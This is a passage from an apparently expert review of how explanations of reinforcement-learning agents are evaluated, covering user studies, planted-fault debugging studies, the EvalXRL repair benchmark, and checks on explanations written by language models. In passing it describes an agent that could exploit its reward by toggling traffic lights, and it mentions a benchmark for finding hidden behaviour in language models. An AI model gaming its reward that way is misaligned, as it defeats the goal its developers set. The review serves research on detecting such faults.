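With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, participants most often thought that the agent trying to die was eating dots. The researchers suggest that people expected the network to attend to the same things they would. The overall score was close enough to 25 per cent that participants could have been guessing.

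### Confidence without accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. Few people chose the extremes, so the next table combines the two lowest levels into one group and the two highest into another. The number of answers is in brackets.

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
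| Reward forecast | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Sentence naming the next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

Participants' confidence predicted their accuracy for the videos. For the other three explanations, participants felt confident about 588 answers and got 29 per cent of them right. For the sentences, accuracy was nearly the same for "unconfident", "neutral" and "confident" answers (28.6, 28.7 and 29.7 per cent). Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the sentences, which overstates the pattern because the decline depends on 9 "very unconfident" answers and 48 "very confident" ones.

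The researchers fairly call the participants overconfident, since they felt confident while doing about as well as guessing. But participants rated their confidence in words, which doesn't show how much they overestimated themselves. If they had estimated the probability that each answer was right, the researchers could have compared the estimates directly with the results.

After answering four questions with one kind of explanation, participants rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos averaged 3.56 out of 5, the sentences 3.50, the saliency maps 3.23 and the forecasts 3.01. A developer choosing by these ratings would have picked the videos, which also had the highest accuracy. But the sentences were rated only 0.06 points lower, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. The forecasts had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy.

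Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between individual participants' accuracy and their ratings of understanding or ease. This was partly unavoidable, because each person answered only four questions per explanation. When nearly everyone is guessing, the differences between such scores are mostly luck, which no rating could predict. The missing correlation for the saliency maps is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge themselves. The participants' high confidence is stronger evidence, because people who were guessing should have said they were unsure.

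### How far the Ms. Pacman results carry

The task favoured explanations of the future, because a goal becomes visible only over many moves. SARFA was designed to explain a single move, and the ranking might have been reversed if the question had been about what influenced that move. Towers also developed the two highest-ranked methods. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but researchers with no stake in any of the methods should repeat it with other tasks.

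The study covers one game, one agent per goal and 20 game situations. The agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals, which may have misled people who reasoned correctly. Participants judged each agent from a single moment, whereas a developer could watch whole episodes. No group watched ordinary footage of the agents, so it is unclear whether the videos helped because they came from similar situations or because they showed the agent playing.

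The participants were also lay people, who spent a median of 14 minutes on the entire survey. Some said that the task or the explanations had confused them, and the researchers would rewrite the descriptions if they ran the study again. Reading the forecasts requires some knowledge of how rewards work, so developers might do much better with them. A different version of the forecasts might also help lay people, such as one that states outright that the agent expects a penalty for every moment it stays alive. The scores apply only to these versions of the four methods, so they don't show that saliency maps or reward forecasts in general are useless for identifying goals.

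### When ratings follow performance

Other studies of agents have found similar gaps between what people think of an explanation and how much it helps them. The reward bars that Septon and colleagues tested made people better at judging an agent's priorities, but not more confident or satisfied. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), 20 people compared two styles of explanation for a robot that talks to groups, and chose one of them in 45 of 80 comparisons. Neither style helped them predict what the robot would do. According to the paper, several behaviours were often plausible at once, so the task may have been too hard.

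*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people notice when an explanation is empty. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age for people to start claiming a US state pension, with useful explanations, empty ones or none. A useful explanation might say that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The empty version said only that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. In a later test without explanations, participants who had practised with useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those given empty ones and 2.87 for those given none. Yet those given useful explanations and those given empty ones were equally satisfied with the program. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), used chess puzzles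 and also found better scores with useful explanations but no difference in ratings.

However, individual ratings in the pension study did follow performance. People who made smaller errors felt better prepared by the practice (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). They saw their errors after every answer, so they knew how well they were doing. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected people's own success more than the quality of the explanation.

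People don't always prefer the explanation that helped them more, even when they know their scores. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports two experiments in which people rated explanations on seven measures from Hoffman and colleagues. In one, 20 people used summaries to answer 6 questions, and got an average of 4.25 right with the new method and 3.1 with the old one. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, but rated the new method higher only on completeness. In the other, 21 people answered questions about when and why agents do certain tasks. The new explanations improved their accuracy and were rated higher on all seven measures. Relative to the variation between people, the gain in accuracy was more than twice as large as in the summary experiment. People may notice that an explanation is better only when the difference is large,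 but two small experiments aren't enough to establish that.

Baer and colleagues varied the quality of an explanation. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heat map marked this stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted area was correct. With fully correct heat maps, people predicted 69.0 per cent of the decisions, and their ratings correlated moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the least accurate group, people predicted 52.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, but 37 per cent of them still said they understood how the AI worked.

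In the group with 85 per cent correct heat maps, some people still predicted well. Performance therefore varied enough for ratings to correlate with it, but most of the correlations were already close to zero. If this holds for agents, even a slightly wrong explanation may make ratings uninformative, and users can rarely check for such errors.

### Prediction tasks can mislead too

A high score on a prediction task doesn't guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who had fully correct heat maps and predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions, only 12 could describe the rule the AI used. Nine described a wrong rule, and two said they had found no pattern. The graphs were abstract, so some people may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

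*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with the decision that the explanations were meant to support. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were given both the AI's advice and its explanations.

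People predicted the AI's answer equally well with both explanations (64 per cent), and 62 per cent preferred the examples of similar meals. When they judged the meals themselves, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists and 65 per cent placed more trust in the AI that used them. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people still answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with similar meals, compared with 48 per cent with ingredient lists. The prediction task had not revealed this difference, and most people who judged the meals preferred the explanation that was less helpful for noticing the AI's mistakes. A repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

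Buçinca and colleagues attribute the conflict to effort. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the advice. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The Ms. Pacman participants had nothing to do except study the explanations, so even though the videos helped them, they may not help a developer who is busy looking for a fault.

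## Do explanations help find and repair a faulty agent?

Someone looking for a fault needs to learn something new about the agent. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by planting a fault, giving people the explanation and checking whether they find the fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can mark people's answers as right or wrong.

In *Beyond Value* (2022), AI researchers used an interface to check the predictions an agent made while planning its moves in a complex strategy game. They found flaws that nobody had known about, which is more realistic than finding a planted one. But there is no complete list of an ordinary faulty agent's flaws, so nobody could say how many they had missed.

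### Frogger agents with built-in limitations

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, on logs, to reach a lily pad. One agent was well tuned. Another noticed cars from more than twice as far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third lost 10,000 points instead of 200 for dying in the river, and earned only 5,000 for reaching a lily pad. It never reached one in 2,000 test games, and usually died when a car hit it on the grass beside the river.

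The researchers made 11 kinds of video summary, including ones that showed the situations each agent valued most, valued least or encountered most often. They analysed answers from 77 people, who each saw six kinds and believed the players were human. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

No kind of summary worked for every agent and every question. People who watched clips of common situations were the most accurate at comparing the agents on reaching advanced levels, but the least accurate at comparing them on needing help. Clips of rare situations had roughly the opposite effect. A mixture of the two worked well for both comparisons. A summary with one clip of every type did poorly and left people the least confident.

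The results for the agent that avoided the river are hard to interpret because of how the answers were marked. Sequeira and Gervasio determined where an agent needed practice by counting where it died. This agent never died in the river, so participants who said it needed practice there were marked wrong, even though they had found the planted fault. All 11 summaries scored badly on this question. The researchers attributed the low scores to the agent's behaviour, which they said was too limited for any summary to capture, but the marking may be partly responsible.

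Their measure of how accurately people judged each agent's overall ability had a similar problem. It compared the spread of participants' ratings with the spread of the agent's results, but this agent reached the same level and lost the same number of lives in every game. When the results don't vary, the formula gives nearly the worst possible score almost regardless of how people rate the agent.

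The study also had no group that watched randomly chosen footage. Participants answered questions about what the agents could do, but they did not have to identify the agents' faults, such as one agent seeing too far or another having received the wrong penalty.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked people to identify the fault itself. Their agents played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind barriers.

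The researchers needed a fault that people would not notice just by watching, and several attempts failed. An agent that saw half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Hiding the barriers from an agent had no effect, because it had learned where they were. An agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. The researchers finally covered the part of the screen that contained the agent's ship. With extra training, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one.

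Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched both agents play one game and said which one was faulty and what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 screenshots, each next to a changed version in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. Half saw changed versions that a neural network had generated. The others saw real frames from recorded play, chosen because the agent's network processed them similarly to the original screenshots but the agent took a different action. Participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own answers, and answered the original questions again.

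| | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent after the video | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Picked it after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Also named the exact fault | 18 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The generated images raised the share of people who picked the faulty agent from 57 to 90 per cent. Nobody in this group had named the exact fault after the video. The clue was that the ship never moved in the images for the faulty agent, because the ship's position didn't affect what the agent did. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and some showed the ship in a new place, which concealed the fault. Guessing would get both answers right one time in eight, so 5 out of 30 is hardly better than chance.

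The extra time and the chart probably don't explain the improvement, because people who saw real frames had the same time and the same kind of chart but did not improve. However, no group answered twice without seeing explanations, so the study did not test this directly. The decline from 19 to 14 among people who saw real frames was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that any explanation is better than none.

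This is the strongest result from the planted-fault studies, but it covers only one fault, and the fault suits the explanation unusually well. If an agent sees everything but has learned the wrong goal, no object will stay conspicuously still. The researchers also gave the image generator a different setting for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, which a developer who doesn't yet know which agent is faulty could not do.

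The clue also appeared with another image generator. When Huber and colleagues applied their own method to the faulty agent, the ship again stayed still, while it sometimes moved in the images for the normal agent. But participants in their user study saw only Pacman.

### Searching for a trigger

Participants in the Space Invaders study had to use images the researchers had selected. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people choose what to look at. In the version for a simulated car, the user picks conditions from menus to specify how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4.

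The program turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. It converts the formula into an automaton, a procedure that reads a recording step by step and signals when the conditions are met. The program reads forwards to find where a matching passage ends, then backwards to find where it starts, so it reads each recording at most twice. The user sees up to four matching clips at a time and can change the query.

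Lay people could learn to use the menus. In a test with 38 participants, about 90 per cent answered correctly on four of the six questions about matching queries with clips or descriptions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or overlooking the condition on what happens in between.

Amitai and colleagues then gave 13 graduate students a faulty agent. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Participants watched two videos of this behavior and suggested what might trigger it. Eight then checked their ideas with ASQ-IT, and five with a fixed series of 40 HIGHLIGHTS videos. Participants earned three points for naming only the exact trigger, two for including it among several suggestions, and one for a partly correct answer.

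| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Average score for the first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |

People with the passive summary, HIGHLIGHTS, started with better hypotheses. They had used it only in an earlier exercise with another faulty agent, so any effect it had was on how they approached the new one. Their suggestions stayed close to the examples in that exercise, while three of the ASQ-IT users had other ideas, such as the car's speed. The HIGHLIGHTS group also made more suggestions per person (1.8 versus 1.25), which gave them more chances to include the right one. With only 13 people in the study, their better hypotheses may also be due to chance.

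Participants found it harder to check their hypotheses when they couldn't search for clips. Three of the four HIGHLIGHTS participants who had suggested the exact trigger gave it up for a more general answer. To tell whether lane 2 matters, a person has to see the car above another car in a different lane, and a fixed series of videos shows this only by chance. One participant complained that even a hundred videos would not help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis. An ASQ-IT user who started with a wrong theory about speed found the trigger after 9 queries and 72 clips.

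This result is weak evidence for the paper's claim that ASQ-IT is better for debugging. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT users would do at least this well relative to the others about three times in ten. Comparing how much each group improved also gives ASQ-IT an advantage, because its users started with lower scores and had more room to improve. In addition, one of ASQ-IT's developers interviewed every participant.

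The planted trigger combined two conditions that ASQ-IT users could select from the menus. Users could not have searched for a fault that depended on speed or distance, both of which people in the earlier test had asked to control. In their paper on *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues add that each condition is either true or false, so users can't search for behaviour that varies by degree, such as how closely the car follows others.

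Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then using ASQ-IT to examine particular behaviour. This would fit the pattern in the table, but the study did not test the combination.

### A missed combination in a commercial game

*XRL-Bench* describes a fault that nobody planted. Engineers at NetEase were training bots for the online fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players use a skill called ShengLong directly after a left attack, but the bots tended to attack twice before using it.

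The engineers used TabularSHAP to see what influenced the bot's use of the ShengLong skill across many fights. The main factors included whether the skill was available and whether the bot had plenty of health. This matched their expectations, so the overview did not reveal anything wrong. They then looked at a single fight in which the bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12. At step 11, the main factor against using ShengLong was a value in the state that marked it as unavailable.

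That value was wrong because a bug in the programming interface meant the game did not register that the bot was still on the ground after its attack. The policy's behaviour was sensible given this false information, so changing the rewards would probably not have helped. After the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the combination.

None of the studies with planted faults described so far ended in a successful repair. But *XRL-Bench* does not compare its engineers with others who worked without TabularSHAP. Someone who just looked at the recorded state for step 11 might have noticed the wrong value as quickly. The case shows that the method can lead engineers to a real bug, but not whether it saves time or how often it fails to do so. Companies also have more reason to publish a success with their own method than a failure.

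### Scoring the repaired agent

Research on repair is scarce. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which non-experts used interactive explanations to correct a Super Mario agent. It also cites LEGIBLE (2025), a method that finds faults in a policy and corrects them without retraining. LEGIBLE increased the reward of a driving agent by up to 273 per cent. Neither study compared explanation methods on the same set of known faults.

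In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL to make this comparison. They plan to run a pilot next, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. Natan, Stern and Kalech have proposed a related benchmark for algorithms that diagnose faults in agents, but it doesn't test explanations.

In EvalXRL, a language model acts as the programmer. It receives a broken agent, the source code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its ideas. It can run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent before submitting a repair, but it is not asked to name the fault. EvalXRL then measures how well the repaired agent performs in a separate copy of the environment that the programmer cannot alter.

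The planned environments are a treasure grid, a cooling system for a data centre and a network of traffic lights. Some of the faults are mistakes in the code or settings, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Others occur without a bug, as when a cooling agent trained on summer weather is used in winter. An agent could also exploit several of the rewards. For instance, it might switch traffic lights back and forth to let more cars through each second while the queues get longer.

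Three of the faults for the treasure grid can be tried on the small grid at the start of this report. The first lowers the discount factor to 0.3, the second cuts the reward for the large treasure from 10 to 1.5, and the third is reward clipping, a common technique that typically limits every reward to between −1 and 1. The table shows what an agent at B2 would expect from each move, with a discount factor of 0.9 except where the fault changes it.

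| Fault | Right: large treasure | Right: pits | Right: total | Left: small treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.48 | −0.81 | 5.67 | 1 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Large treasure worth 1.5 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Clipped rewards | 0.65 | −0.16 | 0.49 | 1 |

All three faults make the agent go left, so someone who only watches it can't tell them apart. A saliency map that highlights the small treasure would be consistent with any of them. Reward decomposition would do better, because a low discount factor shrinks the parts for the large treasure and the pits equally, while a lower reward for that treasure leaves the part for the pits unchanged.

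The score for a repair is

repair score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P_post is the performance of the repaired agent, P_broken that of the broken agent and P_clean that of an agent without the fault. The benchmark raises negative scores to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 2 points, the clean one 10 and the repaired one 8. The repair score is then (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75.

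The repair score also depends on how well the language model finds bugs without an explanation, so in one control condition the programmer gets none. If the programmer scores 0.60 there and 0.75 with the explanation method, the method has added 0.15. In the other control condition, the programmer gets a plain-language description of the fault, which shows roughly how much an explanation could help at best.

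Limiting the score to the range from 0 to 1 can hide repairs that make the agent worse. Suppose the clean agent earns 10 points and the broken one 2. With some method, half of the repairs raise the broken agent to 8 points, and the other half lower it to −6. The unlimited scores are 0.75 and −1, which average −0.125, but the limited scores average 0.375. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to report the unlimited score as well. The score is also sensitive to random variation when the fault is mild. If the clean agent earns 10 points and the broken one 9, a random variation of half a point changes the score by 0.5.

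### Three predictions

Rachum and colleagues predict that different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods will fit the results. They don't predict which method will suit which fault. If they are right, a researcher who tests a method on one hand-picked problem learns little about its value on other problems.

They also expect that a programmer who knows the fault will sometimes fail to restore the agent completely, because fixing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it. The remaining gap between the repaired agent and the original would show how much of the difficulty lies in engineering the fix, which no explanation of the fault would make easier.

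Their boldest prediction is that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, which they expect when an explanation correctly reports a symptom that isn't the cause. For example, feature importance might show that temperature drives the decisions of a cooling agent with a faulty sensor. A programmer could then spend time adjusting the rewards for temperature and never check the sensor. In AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark for finding hidden behaviour in language models, tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help an AI investigator.

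The planned minimum of six runs for each combination of method and fault may be too small to test this prediction. Even if a method had no effect, each of its six runs would do worse than the matching run without it one time in 64. With four methods and nine faults, there are 36 combinations, so there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one would show this result by luck. Under the correction for multiple tests that Rachum and colleagues have chosen, and one of the two statistical tests they suggest, at least 12 of the 36 combinations would need to show this result before any counted as harmful. With ten runs per combination, a single combination could be enough. They intend to use the pilot to choose the number of runs.

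### Objections to the benchmark

Rachum and colleagues discuss many of the weaknesses themselves. The most obvious is that a language model doesn't read an explanation the way a person does. They propose interviewing about 12 people with programming experience to see whether they agree with the model about which explanations are useful. Until then, they want to treat the benchmark as a filter, because a method that fails to help a literal reader such as a language model is unlikely to help a person. This is doubtful for saliency maps and HIGHLIGHTS videos, which are designed for people to look at. The filter could reject a good method because the language model is poor at interpreting videos.

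Performance with a language model is still worth knowing for its own sake, since language models now do much of the debugging. But explanations may add little if the programmer is already strong. A discount factor of 0.3 is visible in the source code, and a model trained on thousands of similar programs may correct it at once. If the programmer already scores 0.95 without an explanation method, even a perfect explanation can't add more than 0.05. The faults that don't involve a bug in the code are probably a better test. Rachum and colleagues also plan to check whether the model can identify a fault from a description alone, and to add unfamiliar combinations of faults.

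The faults are synthetic, and they leave out many that occur in practice, such as errors in the data pipeline or differences between training and deployment software. Synthetic and real faults can still be similar, as NetEase's bug shows, because a false value in the state is much like a faulty sensor. But the benchmark's designers know which methods they are testing, and this could influence which faults they plant. Taking faults from real incident reports would reduce that risk, though such bugs are often hard to separate from the project they come from.

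Scores will also depend on how each method is presented. The programmer receives a folder of papers, code, instructions and examples for each method, so a clearly written guide could raise a method's score even if the method itself stayed the same. Rachum and colleagues would publish the folders, let a method's developers submit their own, and possibly test a short and a detailed version of each.

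Finally, a successful repair doesn't require understanding. A programmer could replace every setting with its usual value, retrain the agent and get a perfect score without knowing which setting was wrong. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method might raise the score by helping the programmer repair the agent without understanding it, and they claim to measure only one purpose of explanations. A repair without understanding may be enough for a developer who just needs a working agent, but not for one who has to decide whether other agents trained with the same code have the same fault.

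## How are explanations written by language models checked?

Rachum and colleagues plan to use a language model to read explanations, but language models can also write them. When someone asks why an agent made a certain move, the model runs tools such as feature importance and explains their output in ordinary prose. This helps people who can't interpret a table of Shapley values, but it also adds new sources of error. The tools may misrepresent the agent, and the language model may misinterpret their output or rely on information about similar games instead, yet the prose can be just as fluent as in a correct explanation.

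### Testing an explanation by its predictions

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for such explanations, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for progress towards diamonds, the Item Hoarder earns extra reward for a fuller inventory, and the Pacifist loses reward when it attacks monsters. Two agents may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain either one's choice.

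Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios consists of an agent, a state and a question. Some questions are about why the agent does something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Others are about its plans, what it would do if its inventory were empty, or when it will sleep.

To score an explanation, a language model acting as evaluator derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state, and the action the agent should then take. A program makes the change, runs the real policy and compares the actions. The score is the share of correct predictions.

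For example, an explanation might claim that the treasure-grid agent heads for the large treasure. If that treasure were on the left and the agent still went right, the claim would fail. The evaluator chooses the tests, but the policy's behaviour determines the results.

### Checking the draft

Kim and colleagues also developed FAX, a method that tests an explanation before the user sees it. A language model first drafts the explanation using four tools: SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), HIGHLIGHTS, a search for counterfactuals, and a tool for editing the state. It then splits the draft into separate claims and runs up to three tests on each doubtful one. For these tests it can use only the counterfactual search and the state-editing tool, because they show what the policy does in a given state.

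One example is the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was giving priority to gathering iron. The language model first checks the claim's source. If the only support is a SHAP score or general knowledge of Crafter, the claim needs a test, such as removing everything related to iron from the state and running the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the model marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the action changes as the claim implies, the model keeps the claim. If the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous, the model leaves the claim out or words it cautiously.

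Even this test can reject a true claim, because it shows only whether the iron in the current state affects the current action. The agents see only a window of 9 by 7 squares, and an agent that has learned that stone pickaxes lead to iron later might make a stone pickaxe with no iron in view.

The table shows the average scores. Language models rated informativeness and fluency, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

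| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Planned tool use, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same, with general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

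Putting the tool outputs into prose without checking roughly tripled the informativeness rating but did not make the predictions more accurate. The rating could not reflect this because its instructions stated that factual correctness didn't matter. Checking helped most with "why" questions, where the score rose from 0.13 to 0.54. But even with FAX, more than half of all predictions were wrong.

The reflection variant started from the same drafts and tool outputs as FAX. The model had to decide which parts to keep, revise or remove, but had no way to test them. When Kim and colleagues scored the variants again side by side, FAX reached 0.40, while the reflected and unrevised drafts both scored 0.18. Rereading a draft adds no new information about the agent. The model can remove claims that sound odd, but those claims may be true of an agent with unusual rewards.

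FAX also receives the policy's responses to many more edited states. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a variant with the same number of extra queries that were not tied to claims, so some of the gain may come from the additional information alone. FAX and the benchmark also use the same editing tool, so if an explanation reports what happened after a certain edit, the evaluator can copy that result as its prediction. In a separate test on tabular data, the researchers gave such copied predictions less credit, but they describe no such rule for Crafter.

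The difficulty of the test also varies because the predictions come from the explanation itself. A few simple claims about the next move may lead to easier predictions than a description of a long-term strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the faithfulness score together with informativeness, on which FAX did as well as the unchecked drafts. However, nearly every explanation written by a language model received a high informativeness rating, so the rating might not detect a modest loss of content. Kim and colleagues also suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations. This would be a better safeguard, and would also let researchers measure how well the evaluator predicts without any explanation.

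The score also depends on the evaluator's ability. When a smaller model from the same family was the evaluator, FAX still scored highest, but its score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people predict the agents better after reading FAX's explanations. FAX processes about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 14,900 for the same procedure without checking.

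The tabular test shows why the agent should be unfamiliar to the language model. It used classifiers trained on well-known data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model without tools had the highest faithfulness score (0.74, where guessing gives 0.5), probably because it could infer the classifiers' behaviour from general knowledge. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. The score of the model without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX's hardly changed.

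### Turning the text into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts explanations into rules that can run in the environment, so no evaluator is needed. One of the paper's agents adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas. A user can ask when it will tilt an antenna upwards, and a language model translates the question into a database query. A program then groups the matching states, describes each measurement as low, medium or high, and inserts the results into a template. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out information and described some of the data incorrectly.

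Terra and colleagues turn each condition in the text into a rule that recommends an action. When rules conflict, they use a weight to choose between them, such as the share of states matching a rule's condition in which the agent took the recommended action. They count the conditions, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers. They then measure how often the rules match the agent's actions and how much reward the rules earn when used in place of the agent.

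The last two measures, how often the rules match the agent's actions and how well the rules perform, can disagree, as they do for decision trees. In the antenna simulation, the rules that matched the agent most often did so 80.2 per cent of the time and earned 10.10 points. A cruder set that used only "low" and "high" matched it 70.4 per cent of the time but earned 10.88, close to the agent's own 11.08. In Cart Pole, the rules matched about 73 per cent of actions but kept the pole up, on average, only about 17 per cent as long as in the best run.

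This procedure can expose ambiguous or incomplete text, but the program does more than a reader would. When no condition fits a state, for example, it calculates which condition is closest. The score therefore measures how well a program can use the explanation, and a person may do worse.

### Questioning a simulator

FAX drafts an explanation and then tests it, whereas AXIS (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*) collects evidence from a simulator before writing the final explanation. If a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model can add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently from a certain moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. It revises its explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the car stayed in its lane when another vehicle didn't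 merge in front of it, so the model identified the merging vehicle as the cause.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, read the explanations and picked the car's goal and next action from four options each. Without an explanation, it picked the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent of the time. The table compares explanations written from the recorded scene alone with those from AXIS.

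| Model writing the explanation | Goal, scene only | Goal, AXIS | Action, scene only | Action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

AXIS improved goal prediction for four of the five models, but action prediction for only two. The standard errors are around 10 percentage points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The 27 per cent for Llama is more striking. It is about half of what the reader achieved with no explanation, so a poor explanation can apparently mislead a language model as well as a person.

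AXIS also improved the ratings for correctness with all five models, but the comparison favours it. For each question, the researchers used the explanation from whichever round had the best combined rating for correctness and appeal. An ordinary user couldn't pick the best round this way, because the correctness rating relied on an expert's account of the scene, which the user wouldn't have. The evaluator also often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would find superfluous.

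### Language models as judges

Ratings by a language model are cheap, and they often agree with people's. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations on categories including clarity, trust and faithfulness, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's. But people often can't tell whether an explanation has helped them, so a model that reproduces their ratings may also reproduce their mistakes. Ratings of faithfulness are particularly doubtful, because neither a person nor a model can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

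In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used language models both to write explanations and to judge them. Given a state from Cart Pole or Lunar Lander, the agent's action and feature-importance scores, the models explained the action. People and a language model then judged whether each explanation was logically sound and agreed with the scores. The model's judgements correlated closely with the human ones (0.88). Repeated criticism and revision improved larger models' explanations, while additional training helped smaller models more.

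An explanation can match the feature-importance scores without being faithful to the agent. The scores came from integrated gradients, and if they are misleading, both kinds of judge will still pass an explanation that repeats them. FAX avoids this problem by using importance scores only as a source of claims to test.

A language model used as a judge may also favour its own writing. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to explain why agents had failed in two simple games, then used GPT-5, one of the three, to judge the explanations. GPT-5 rated its own explanations highest on most measures, though they may have been the best. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found the judge mostly reliable, but the team regards this as a plausibility check, not a formal validation.

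The main question in one study was whether the models use the data or recall what they know about a famous game. To test this, the researchers removed the name of Lunar Lander and reversed the way the prompt presented the state. The ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the models did not need the name. This doesn't rule out recall, since a model might still recognise the game from the data. Changing the rules of the game, for example by reversing the effect of an engine, would be a harder test.

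### Language models as participants

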